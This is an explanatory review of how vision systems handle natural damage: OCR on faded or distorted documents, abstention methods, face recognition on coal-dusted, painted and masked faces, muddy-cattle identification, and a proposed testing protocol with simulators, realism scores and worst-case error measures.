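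The team photographed each document four times and counted how often a model answered correctly from all four pictures. Doubao-1.5-pro, the best model on the chart questions, was right 79.5 per cent of the time. If its errors had been independent across photographs, it would have got all four right for about 40 per cent of questions (0.795⁴ ≈ 0.40), but it did so for 66.6 per cent. Errors evidently cluster on the same difficult questions, so taking another photograph helps less than it would if errors were independent. It should help even less with fading, which is the same in every photograph.

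Newer models are much more accurate on creased and tilted pages. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) captured each of the 1,355 pages of an existing test in five ways. The score, out of 100, averages how accurately a program reproduces the text, tables and formulas.

| Program | Scanned | Warped | Photographed from a screen | Uneven lighting | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
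| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.43 | 76.26 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |

PP-StructureV3, which passes a page through a series of separate programs, loses more than half its score when the page is tilted, while Gemini-3 Pro's score barely changes. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 did best, but it comes from the same Baidu team that built the test. Since then, the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) has claimed an overall score of 95.24, again for the team's own model. It also reports that the model scored 87.94, just behind a rival's 88.53, on Wild-OmniDocBench, a similar set of folded, crumpled and photographed pages introduced in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026).

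These scores are weak evidence of how well models read faded ink. A tilted or folded page usually still has all its ink, and a program can in principle undo the distortion, but straightening a page can't restore missing strokes. The closest condition to fading in Cui and colleagues' test is a low-quality scan made by repeatedly printing and scanning a page, and the published results don't separate it from the other scans. Both they and the *WildDoc* team retook photographs that people couldn't read, which keeps the scoring fair but removes the pages where a model would be most likely to invent text.

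### Simulated ageing

*Augraphy* (Groleau, Chee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that makes clean pages look as if they came from a dirty printer, scanner or fax machine, or as if their ink had degraded over time. Researchers could use it to fade a page in steps and record when a vision system starts to misread the digits. *RoDLA* (2024) applied 12 kinds of simulated damage at three strengths to build a test of almost 450,000 documents, but it measured whether programs could find the parts of a page, such as headings and tables, not whether they could read them.

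The KIE-HVQA test in *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of a faded amount. It has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts and similar documents, with simulated blur, occlusion or low contrast applied to the answers in the images. A model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and leave spaces for the rest. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely hidden, the right output is "Beau  ful".

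GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0, while a much smaller model that He and colleagues had trained for the task scored 58.1. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in reading ability. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.8) than on the damaged ones (36.1), which would be very strange if the test measured only reading. More likely, it often failed to follow the required answer format, which the smaller model had been trained to use. The results table also lists identical scores in every column for two Qwen models of very different sizes, presumably because of a copying error. AI models helped judge which damaged characters were still visible, so the answer key may contain some of their mistakes.

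Simulations can also be too easy. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes a document question-answering system that used a vision-language model to read pages and scored 0.825 on clean digital pages and 0.756 on simulated scans. With the same model, the system answered only 17.6 per cent of questions correctly on the genuine test scans. The genuine documents were dirtier and longer, and the model couldn't reconstruct their reference codes from context, as it had done with text on the simulated pages.

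| Test | Origin of the damage | Was fading tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardella and colleagues | Collected | Not separately |
| Karamolegkou and colleagues, book scans | Collected, though not chosen for damage | No |
| Lee and colleagues | None (altered spelling on clean pages) | No |
| *WildDoc* | Physical, caused by the researchers | No |
| Cui and colleagues | Physical, caused by the researchers | No |
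| Wild-OmniDocBench | Physical, caused by the researchers | No |
| *RoDLA* | Simulated | Page layout only, not reading |
| He and colleagues | Simulated | Low contrast, without a separate score |

### Stains placed to cause an error

None of these tests searched for damage that makes a particular OCR system misread text. In principle, a search like the one for worn signs could vary the position, shape and darkness of a pale stain or watermark until the system misread a chosen word or number.

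Stains placed by a search could do far more harm than ordinary staining while barely changing the character error rate (CER). Suppose random stains make a program misread 1 per cent of characters. The chance that they affect a particular five-character amount is about 5 per cent, since 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95. A search can target that amount every time. If it makes the program misread one digit and nothing else on a 2,000-character page, the CER is 0.05 per cent.

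Stains add dark marks, whereas fading lightens existing ones. A stain could therefore close the open side of a "3" to make an "8" more easily than it could turn an "8" into a "3". As with the signs, the result would count only if people could still read the original digit. A forger who also wants to deceive people would find it easier to alter the number directly, so a stain found by search is useful mainly when a person will see one amount and a computer will process another.

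### Leaving a gap

A text-recognition program can mark an unclear character instead of guessing, as in "1,?00", so that a person can check the original. This takes little time if only a few characters on a page need checking. Rejecting the whole page is safer, but it discards all the text that the program read correctly.

How often a program should decline depends on the cost of a mistake. If paying a wrong amount costs 50 times as much as having a clerk look it up, the program should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 per cent. This requires a trustworthy estimate of that chance, which is hard to get.

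Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested several ways of estimating it on questions about text in pictures, though not specifically faded documents. One method uses the average probability of the pieces of text in the answer. Another generates five answers and measures how closely they agree. One of the researchers' four scores, effective reliability, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions and gets a share $r$ of those right, its average score is

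$$\text{ER} = c\,(2r - 1)$$

With the probability method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.108 on a general OCR test and got 73.2 per cent of its accepted answers right. So $c$ was 0.108 divided by 0.464, or about 23 per cent. The rest can be calculated from the other published scores.

| Share of all questions | Answer everything | Decline on low probability | Decline on low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 44% | 17% | 14% |
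| Wrong answers | 56% | 6% | 2% |
| Declined | 0% | 77% | 84% |

Declining removed most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the correct ones. That may be acceptable for prescriptions, where someone should check doubtful readings anyway, but it would make little sense for an archive that mainly wants searchable pages.

Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain did worse than either method. Its effective reliability was −0.164, below the roughly −0.11 the same model would have scored by answering everything. This fits the Uruguayan results, where instructions to mark illegible text didn't prevent invented text. Yao and colleagues had more success with small classifiers that use a model's internal values to estimate whether its answer is wrong. The best version was 7.6 per cent more accurate than the best existing method at deciding whether to answer or decline.

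Training a model to leave gaps also looks promising. The model that He and colleagues trained scored within two points of its starting version on each of three ordinary OCR tests, so the training apparently did little harm to its reading of clean documents. They don't report how often it left out characters that a person could have read, which users would need to know to judge the harm on damaged ones.

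Cruder fixes were less dependable. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried rejecting outputs based on their length, but this improved no program's median CER. They also had a language model correct the finished text without seeing the page, which significantly improved the results of four of seven programs in Greek but worsened those of six of seven in Arabic.

All these methods need some sign that a reading is doubtful, and the faded "8" may not provide one. If its left side has vanished completely, it looks like a clean "3", and a program can misread it with high confidence. Fading in the neighbouring characters might be a clue. On an invoice, the program can also check whether the items add up to the total, but a single amount in a letter has nothing to check it against.

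## Dusty faces and muddy animals

A camera at a mine gate or a milking parlour has to identify one individual among hundreds that look much alike, whereas a program that reads invoices chooses among a few dozen characters and a sign classifier among a dozen or so signs. The list of individuals also changes whenever the mine hires someone or a calf is born. Coal dust and mud cover the surface that the program compares.

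Irshad and colleagues did not test dusty faces or muddy animals. The closest measurements come from photographs of 40 people with and without coal ash on their faces, 500 pairs of photographs of people with and without face paint or tattoos, and several million photographs, many with masks drawn on by software. None of the cattle studies discussed here reports an error rate for mud.

### How a program matches a face

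The program first finds the face in the picture and crops it so that the features always appear in roughly the same place. For cows, *ReCowGnition* (Huber, Kiesewalter and colleagues, 2026) lined the pictures up by the muzzle. A neural network then turns the crop into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. During training, the network learns to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same individual and different vectors for different individuals. The system can then enrol a new worker or animal by storing a vector under a name, without the retraining that a network with one output for each individual would need.

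When the camera takes a new picture, the system compares its vector $p$ with a stored vector $g$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(p,g)=\frac{p\cdot g}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (BC, Chaudhary and Nepal, 2026) used vectors of 512 numbers, but this invented example uses only three. The similarity threshold is 0.60, and a worker called Ana arrives at the gate with a clean face, which gives the vector (0.80, 0.60, 0). After her shift, dust changes the vector to (0.48, 0.36, 0.80). All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

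| Stored vector | Similarity to Ana's clean picture | Similarity to Ana's dusty picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Ben (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Carl (0.60, 0, −0.80) | 0.48 | −0.35 |

The similarity between Ana's dusty picture and her own stored vector falls just short of the threshold, so a gate that checks only whether she is Ana rejects her. A gate that searches its whole list would let her in and record her as Ben.

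Refusing Ana is a false non-match, in which two pictures of the same individual score below the threshold. Taking her for Ben is a false match, in which pictures of different individuals reach it. For $N$ comparisons of the same individual with scores $u_i$, $M$ comparisons of different individuals with scores $v_i$, and a threshold $T$, the two error rates are

$$\text{FNMR}(T)=\frac{\#\{i: u_i<T\}}{N},\qquad \text{FMR}(T)=\frac{\#\{i: v_i\ge T\}}{M}$$

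Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would let Ana in, but it would also admit any stranger who scores between 0.55 and 0.60. The false rejection rate therefore means little without the false acceptance rate, and vice versa.

In a space of 512 dimensions, a vector can move away from Ana's in many directions, and very few of them lead to a particular colleague's. If dust shifted vectors at random, it would cause far more refusals than false matches. A longer list makes a false match more likely, because each comparison with the wrong person could produce one. At a rate of 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons, a search through 500 workers has about a 0.5 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the errors are independent.

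### Coal ash on miners' faces

The most direct study of dirty skin is *Mining Security Assessment in an Underground Environment* (2024), by Liu, Qi and colleagues. They photographed 40 people 21 times each: seven times without coal ash, seven with a light covering and seven with a heavy one. They trained a network on CelebA, a large public collection of celebrities' faces, and then adjusted it using the 840 miner photographs. In describing the photographs, they don't say whether the ash came from a working shift or was applied for the camera.

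Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.26 per cent and a recall of 94.17 per cent. Recall is the share of each person's pictures that the network assigns to that person. In their abstract, they say these figures are for miners underground, but the figures seem to come from a comparison with older networks that they describe alongside their work on CelebA, so it is unclear how many of the tested faces had any ash on them.

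Even if all of them were miners, it is hard to judge the effect of ash from one overall figure. The network's accuracy on heavily covered faces would be 97 per cent if ash made no difference, but about 92 per cent if the three conditions were equally common in the test and the network made no mistakes on clean or lightly covered faces. Separate results for the three conditions would show how much ash affects accuracy, and the photographs are well suited to producing them.

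The researchers also ran the system for 60 working hours in a tunnel under excavation, with six registered members of staff. On average, it recognised them correctly 91.34 per cent of the time and missed fewer than 5 per cent. If both percentages refer to the same set of attempts, more than 3.6 per cent ended in another error, presumably the wrong name. That is a noticeable share for a system with only six people to tell apart, and a real mine may employ hundreds.

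Darkness and airborne dust in the tunnels, rather than ash on the skin, may have caused these errors. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Face Recognition Method for Underground Engineering Based on Dual-Target Domain Adaptation*, attribute errors underground to noise and motion blur caused by poor light and dust, even when the camera uses near-infrared light. These problems would also affect images of workers with clean faces. Separating the two causes would require photographing workers with dusty faces in good light and workers with clean faces in the tunnel.

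*Study on the Recognition of Coal Miners' Unsafe Behavior and Status* mentions an earlier method for recognising miners in helmets, which processed the pictures before matching to reduce the effect of coal ash. The paper says in a single sentence that the method solved the problem, and gives no error rate.

### Paint and tattoos

Face paint covers skin more completely than most dust does, and researchers have measured its effect in more detail. In *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of photographs from Google image search and YouTube. Half the pairs show a person with and without face paint, and the other half show a person with and without facial tattoos. Nearly all the paint and tattoos were real, but the researchers made some of the "without" pictures by digitally removing a tattoo.

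They tested the open-source program ArcFace and a commercial program. They set the matching threshold so that the programs wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

| Share of face covered | ArcFace: no usable vector | ArcFace: all refusals | Commercial: no usable vector | Commercial: all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a third | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One to two thirds | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
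| Over two thirds | 20.4% | 30.9% | 10.9% | 19.8% |

Small coverings caused no refusals, but the largest caused many. For heavily covered faces, about two thirds of ArcFace's refusals occurred before it compared anything, because it failed to produce a usable vector from the picture. The example of Ana doesn't include this failure. A better way of comparing vectors wouldn't help people refused for this reason, and they might also be unable to enrol.

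The bottom row covers only the 147 photographs with more than two thirds of the face covered, so ArcFace's 20.4 per cent is 30 faces. The pairs also differ in lighting and picture quality. ArcFace's average similarity was 0.69 for pairs with small coverings, compared with 0.61 for ordinary pairs of uncovered faces from two other collections. Paint surely doesn't make people easier to recognise, so the difference must come largely from the photographs. The steep fall to 0.43 for the largest coverings is harder to explain that way.

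These results are only a rough guide to camouflage paint. Soldiers may cover the whole face with it, which would put them in the bottom row. But Ibsen and colleagues describe paintings common at festivals and sports events, and their main results combine paint with tattoos. None of the studies here reports a separate error rate for camouflage paint. The results apply even less to coal dust, because it lacks the sharp edges and bright colours of a painted flag.

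They also didn't test whether paint causes false matches, since all the pairs of strangers had uncovered faces. The results don't show whether ArcFace would mistake two football supporters with the same colours on their cheeks for the same person.

Dirt doesn't change who someone is, so a dirty face still has a correct identification, but people may not be able to make it. Ibsen and colleagues cite an experiment in which traditional spiral tattoos severely impaired people's ability to recognise faces. A guard at a mine gate might also have trouble with a blackened face. Neither the Ibsen study nor the one on coal ash asked people to match the pictures the machines were given, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty is peculiar to machines.

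### Masks on six million photographs

The largest tests of covered faces followed the arrival of COVID-19. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face-recognition programs that developers submit. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) covered 89 programs from before the pandemic. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, by the same researchers (November 2020), added newer programs, for a total of 152.

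The researchers compared good portraits from immigration applications with webcam pictures of travellers at the US border, using 6.2 million photographs. The November test made about 3.2 million comparisons of the same person and 200 million of different people. The researchers simulated the masks with a program that located points on each face and drew a mask of uniform colour over it, so they could test the same photograph with masks of several shapes, sizes and colours.

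At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the best programs failed to match about 0.3 per cent of people without masks and about 5 per cent of people in the largest mask, which hid around 70 per cent of the face. Some other programs that did well on bare faces did much worse on masked ones, and the newer programs in this group rejected between 10 and 40 per cent of masked pictures. For the median newer program, a mask below the nose multiplied the false non-match rate by about 6, and one reaching almost to the eyes multiplied it by about 30.

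False matches usually became slightly rarer when only the new picture showed a mask, because the masked face looked less like every stored portrait, including its owner's. But when both pictures showed masks, most programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, while many wrongly rejected fewer people than when only one picture was masked.

A shift that affects everyone in the same way would explain this pattern. Ana's dusty vector in the example equals 0.6 times her clean vector plus 0.8 times a "dust" direction, (0, 0, 1). Suppose a stranger's clean vector is at right angles to both Ana's and the dust direction, and dust shifts it in the same way. (Three numbers leave room for only one such stranger, but 512 leave plenty.) For a covering that keeps a share $a$ of the original vector and adds a share $b$ of the common direction, with $a^2+b^2=1$, the similarities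 are

$$\cos(\text{clean Ana, dusty Ana})=a,\qquad \cos(\text{dusty Ana, dusty stranger})=b^2$$

With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.8$, the stranger scores 0.64, above the threshold of 0.60. Two dusty pictures of Ana would score at least 0.98 if their clean versions scored 0.96. The dust therefore makes her easier to recognise but also easier to confuse with other dusty people. This result comes from a model and has not been measured, but it suggests that enrolling miners while their faces are dirty could be a poor way to reduce refusals.

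The problem is avoidable. Two programs, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept a roughly constant false match rate regardless of which pictures had masks. Some developers cut their error rates on masked faces tenfold within months in 2020, and developers have had six years since then to improve their software, so current programs may do much better than these figures.

Ngan and colleagues caution that drawn masks miss some effects of real ones, such as how a dark mask can make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes. *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (2020) used images of people wearing real masks, but its dataset was small. Scores for the same person moved much closer to those for strangers in all three programs tested, but the commercial program's matching accuracy didn't suffer significantly. This agrees with NIST's finding that programs vary greatly.

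### Why dust is harder to describe than a mask

A mask has a known position and a clear edge, so a program can detect it and ignore what it covers. Ngan and colleagues outline a program that uses the whole face when neither picture shows a mask and only the area around the eyes when either does. Dust has no clear edge that a program could use to find the area to ignore, and it also settles around the eyes.

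Dust also lets some of the skin show through. If $I$ is the brightness of clean skin, $D$ that of the dust and $a$ the share of the surface that the dust hides, the camera records roughly

$$I'=(1-a)\,I+a\,D$$

Suppose a cheek has a brightness of 150 and the fold beside the nose 100. A film of dark dust with $D=60$ and $a=0.4$ changes these to 114 and 84, so the difference falls from 50 to 30. An even film like this would be fairly harmless, because software can stretch the contrast again. But real dust collects in creases and comes off where someone sweats or wipes their forehead, so $a$ varies across the face and over the day. The dust can then add lines and patches that look like features of the skin.

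It is unclear whether dust hampers face recognition more than a mask does. The best programs in NIST's tests recognised about 95 per cent of masked people from the 30 per cent of the face that remained visible. A thin film of dust leaves traces of the whole face, so a good program might cope with it easily. But many programs made more errors with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, and the researchers couldn't identify why. If colour can affect accuracy even when the hidden area is the same, results for black coal dust may not hold for pale cement dust.

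### Cattle covered in mud

Farmers mostly identify cattle by ear tags, which can tear off or end up on the wrong animal. A camera could use the animal's own markings instead, though mud should affect some of these more than others. *SURABHI*, a method for recognising Holstein cows, uses the black and white pattern on the back because the back has more room for variation than the face. Dark, wet mud changes this pattern mainly where it covers white patches, and pale, dry mud mainly where it covers black ones. The muzzle has a fine pattern of beads and ridges, like a fingerprint, so a smear that would hardly matter on the back could hide much of it.

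The results are excellent on undamaged patterns. *Advanced Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques for Enhanced Cattle Identification* (2026), a review, reports F1 scores of 93 to 100 per cent for the best methods of identifying cattle by their muzzles. The F1 score combines recall with the share of identifications that are correct. Most such tests include only animals already known to the system. A system designed only for known animals has to misidentify any new animal as one of them.

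BC and colleagues tested whether a system could also reject cattle it had not enrolled. Using photographs from a US feedlot, they enrolled 124 animals in each round, set the threshold with another 50 and tested it on 75 more. Their target error rate for pictures of unenrolled cattle was 1 per cent. Their own network wrongly accepted 1.03 per cent of these pictures and correctly identified 96.5 per cent of the pictures of enrolled cattle. MegaDescriptor-L, a larger network trained on many species, correctly identified 98.2 per cent but wrongly accepted 2.44 per cent.

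The larger network's threshold missed its target by a factor of 2.4, even though it was only applied to different animals in the same herd. A change from a dry summer to a muddy winter could well shift the scores further. BC and colleagues recommend resetting the threshold on each farm. Given the results of the mask tests, it would be sensible to include muddy animals.

The same study suggests that when pictures match poorly, the most likely error is rejecting a known animal as unknown. The researchers enrolled new animals using a single photograph of each. With their own network, the right animal came first in 91.1 per cent of searches, but came first and passed the threshold in only 75.6 per cent. So in at least 15 of every 100 searches, the system found the right animal and then rejected it. With eight enrolment photographs, these figures rose to 97.1 and 89.4 per cent. Most of the failures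 were refusals, as in the tests with one masked picture, but here they were caused by too few stored photographs, not mud. BC and colleagues list soiling and moisture on the muzzle among the conditions they didn't evaluate.

Huber and colleagues' collection may be closer to farm conditions. They fixed a camera at the exit of a walkway on a German dairy farm and filmed cows leaving milking, which produced 6,838 pictures of 161 animals. They single out the difficulties that many of the cows are related and that cows can tilt their heads much further than people can, but they don't mention mud as a difficulty. They cite earlier studies of partly hidden cow faces, but those faces may have been hidden by a fence rail or another cow rather than by mud.

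Mud could even make cattle easier to recognise in a poorly designed test. If the stored picture and the new one come from the same afternoon, the network can recognise the cow by a splash that appears in both but will be gone a week later. BC and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't rule out similar clues from the recording session, the background or the camera. A fair test of muddy cattle would compare pictures taken on different days and confirm the animals' identities by some other means, such as the farm records that Huber and colleagues used.

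### Who bears the mistake

When the stored picture is clean and only the new one is dirty, the available evidence suggests that the system's errors are mainly refusals of people it should accept. The worker at the gate is affected most, by having to wait and perhaps losing pay. Ngan and colleagues point out that people can often fix an ordinary refusal by trying again with a better pose or expression, but that this may not work when a mask is the cause. Dust also stays on the face for a second attempt. A worker can wash, if there is water nearby, or show a badge, if the site still accepts one. People with the dirtiest jobs would be refused most often.

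False matches may be rarer, but they are harder to notice. A refused worker complains, whereas one whom the gate admits under a colleague's name may walk on without knowing. The main danger, going by the masks, is when both pictures are dirty. A hundredfold rise would turn a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one false match in a search of 500 workers would go from about 0.5 to 39 per cent. (NIST tested only one-to-one comparisons, and nobody has shown that dust has as large an effect.)

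Liu and colleagues want their system to show rescuers who is trapped in a mine and where. If it fails to recognise a miner, the gap in the list at least shows that someone is unaccounted for, but if it records him as a colleague who has already gone home, rescuers may look for the wrong man.

When the system returns no match, someone on the farm can usually identify the animal by its ear tag. A false match can put a vaccination or treatment on another animal's record, and the sick cow may then miss a dose or get one twice. Such mix-ups can happen even without a muddy picture. BC and colleagues checked the public collection of muzzle photographs and removed 19 of its 268 identities as duplicates, because the same animal had been filed under two names.

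## How to test a system against natural damage

The studies of muddy cattle, dusty faces and worn signs all lack figures that a fuller test would provide. Such a test would have the following steps.

| Step | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the damage processes | A list of what the test covers and what it leaves out |
| 2. Collect really damaged objects | Error rates on real damage, and a standard for judging a simulator |
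| 3. Build a simulator and check it against them | Many more damaged images, with known severity |
| 4. Have people label the images | The right answer for each image, or evidence that it no longer has one |
| 5. Measure average error | How often random damage causes mistakes |
| 6. Search for the worst case | Whether a harmful pattern exists |
| 7. Print or damage real objects and photograph them | Whether the results hold outside the computer |
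| 8. Retrain the system and test again | Whether the errors have gone or only moved |

The order matters because a search exploits flaws in the test as well as in the vision system. It may find marks that no real object has if nobody has checked the simulator, or images whose correct answer has changed if nobody has checked the labels.

### Choosing and collecting the damage

The list of processes should include combinations, since a sign usually fades and gets dirty over the same years. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, tested classifiers on photographs of house numbers that differed from the training photographs in two ways at once. An ordinary classifier got 54.9 per cent right when the new photographs were brighter and had more contrast, but only 13.6 per cent when they were brighter and had less contrast, a difference that testing brightness alone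 would have missed. The second combination is roughly how bleaching changes a sign.

The way testers find damaged objects can affect the average error as much as the classifier does. Suppose a classifier misreads 1 per cent of lightly worn signs, 6 per cent of moderately worn ones and 40 per cent of badly worn ones. If those groups make up 80, 17 and 3 per cent of the worn signs along a road, the overall error rate is 3 per cent. People who upload pictures of damaged signs probably prefer spectacular ones, so a web collection might contain 20, 40 and 40 per cent. The same classifier would then have an error rate of 18.6 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

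Testers can get a representative sample of damage by photographing every sign on randomly chosen stretches of road. Alternatively, they can grade the severity of the damage in each web photograph and weight the results to match a road survey. Either way, they should photograph undamaged signs with the same cameras and in the same weather, or they won't know how many of the errors come from the damage.

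### A simulator as a set of allowed changes

A simulator can be written as a function $G(x,z)$, where $x$ is the clean image and $z$ is a list of numbers that determines the damage. In the sign experiment, $z$ was the damage style code. Limiting the size of $z$ gives the perturbation set, which contains every altered version that the test allows:

$$S(x)=\{G(x,z):\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

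This definition comes from Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, who also proposed two ways to check such a set against real examples. Both need pairs of images, a clean $x$ and a damaged version $\tilde{x}$ of the same thing. The first check looks for the closest match that the simulator can produce:

$$\min_{\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon} d\big(G(x,z),\tilde{x}\big)\le\delta$$

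Here $d$ measures the difference between two images and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference. A simulator that can't produce rust will fail this check on a rusty sign. But one that can produce any image will pass, even though it can also change a "50" to an "80". The second check therefore requires the simulator to give real damage a high probability when it samples $z$ at random. Passing the first check makes a simulator more useful for worst-case searches, and passing the second makes it more useful for measuring averages.

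Wong and Kolter trained a simulator on small photographs with blur, weather effects and digital corruptions. Its closest matches had an average error of 0.005, and its random draws averaged 0.029. Both figures are low, but a pixel-by-pixel difference is a poor measure for thin damage. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a crack one pixel wide crosses a picture 256 pixels square, changing the brightness of each pixel it covers by 0.5. A simulator that left out the crack would have a mean squared error of only 0.001. A check for cracks should compare the cracked area separately.

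The need for paired photographs makes some objects much easier to study than others. Fruit rots within days or weeks, so a fixed camera can record the same banana from fresh to black. A researcher can photograph a phone before and after a drop. Signs take years to deteriorate, so Irshad and colleagues used unpaired photographs. Robey and colleagues also used unpaired photographs to study weather.

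Testers also need to fix the allowed region before they start searching. AdvWT, the search method for worn signs, limits the change in each round but not the total. If one number in the code moved to its upper limit in all 15 rounds, it would grow by a factor of $1.1\times1.2\times\dots\times2.5$, or about 4,270, though few searches would come anywhere near that.

### What realism scores miss

A common realism score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns every real and simulated image into a list of features, and the score compares the averages $\mu$ and the spreads $\Sigma$ of the two groups:

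$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_s\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\big)$$

With one feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and zero means both match.

Irshad and colleagues calculated a version of this score with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They compared AdvWT's signs with those from Natural Color Fool, which changes colours but adds no cracks or rust.

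| Real damaged signs used for comparison | AdvWT | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own collection | 25.46 | 37.01 |
| An external collection | 71.64 | 89.34 |

AdvWT's damage is closer to real damage than the other method's in both rows, but this is a weak test because the other method can't draw cracks. The distance between two halves of the set of real damaged signs would be a more useful comparison, because it would show how low a score is achievable. AdvWT's score is almost three times as high on the external collection. The other method's score rises too, so some of the increase must come from the collection itself, for example from different cameras or fewer images.

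None of the four 95 per cent confidence intervals contains its own estimate. The interval for the estimate of 25.46, for instance, runs from 26.27 to 27.89. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling their images, which repeats some and omits others. This reduces the variety in each sample and probably raised the scores. Correcting the intervals would probably not change the ranking of the two methods, but the intervals as given are unreliable.

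A bad simulator could still get a perfect FID score. Suppose real signs have an average severity of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and most are near the average. A simulator that gave half its signs a severity of 3 and the other half 7 would have the same average and standard deviation, so its FID on this feature would be zero, even though it never produced the most common kind of sign. Because FID compares groups of images, it also can't detect that a particular "50" has turned into an "80".

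Human ratings avoid some of these problems, because people can notice a crack that ends in an odd place. In the sign study, ratings differed significantly between real signs, AdvWT and two light-based attacks. But the light-based attacks scored about 2 out of 5, while real signs and AdvWT scored about 4, so there would have been a significant difference whether or not people could tell AdvWT's signs from real ones. Researchers could settle that by showing people one real and one simulated sign and asking which is real. People who couldn't tell would be right about half the time.

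The most relevant check of a damage simulator is to compare the classifier's errors on real and simulated signs. If the classifier misclassifies 10 per cent of real signs with moderate wear, it should misclassify about 10 per cent of similarly worn simulated signs and confuse the same pairs of numbers. A simulator that passes this check is useful for testing that classifier, even if its rust looks unconvincing to people.

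### Rotten fruit and the right answer

The right label for rotten fruit depends on the task. Browning doesn't change the correct label for a supermarket scale that only has to recognise a banana, but it can for a machine that grades bananas for freshness.

A simulated image usually keeps the label of the clean picture, so the test can rank a worse fruit grader above a better one. Suppose testers add browning to 1,000 pictures of fresh bananas, and 600 of the results look spoiled. A perfect grader would reject those 600, but because they are still labelled "fresh", the test would record an error rate of 60 per cent. A grader that ignored browning completely would have an error rate of zero. Retraining on these images would be worse still, because it would teach the grader to accept rotten fruit.

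A banana that has turned black and collapsed is still a banana, and photographs taken since it was fresh can prove it. But someone who sees only the last photograph may not recognise it, so a system's mistake on that photograph is weak evidence of a difference between machines and people. The test should record both what the object is and whether people can recognise it.

Testers could show each image to ten people and count it as readable if at least nine give the right answer. People should have a "can't tell" option and shouldn't see the clean picture first.

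People need to label the images again after any search, since the search may have made some of them unreadable. If a search fools a classifier on 91 of 100 signs and people can read 60 of the 91 altered versions, the attack success rate is at least 60 per cent, counting only readable signs as successes. The true rate could be higher because the search stopped at the first error for each sign, and a longer search might have found a readable error for some of the other 31.

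### Average error, probability of failure and the worst case

With a checked simulator and checked labels, testers can measure errors in three ways. Let $e(x,z)$ be 1 if the classifier misreads the image $G(x,z)$ and 0 if it reads it correctly. The damage $z$ follows a probability distribution, which ideally matches how often each pattern occurs in the world. The measures are

$$\text{average error}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\,[e(x,z)]$$

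$$\text{share of fragile objects}=P_x\big(P_z(e(x,z)=1)>\rho\big)$$

$$\text{worst-case error}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon}e(x,z)\Big]$$

The second measure counts an object as fragile if more than a share $\rho$ of its possible damage causes an error. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* as a compromise between the average and the worst case.

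Suppose 90 per cent of signs each fail under 0.1 per cent of damage patterns, and the other 10 per cent each fail under half of them. The average error is about 5 per cent. With $\rho$ at 1 per cent, 10 per cent of signs are fragile. The worst-case error is 100 per cent, because every sign fails under at least one pattern. The second measure, the share of fragile signs, would be the most useful to a road authority deciding which signs to replace first.

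Robey and colleagues calculated all three on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the photographs with noise that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Average under random noise | Images that withstand at least 99% of the noise | Worst case found by a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
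| Adversarial (against searched noise) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic (against the worst share of random noise) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

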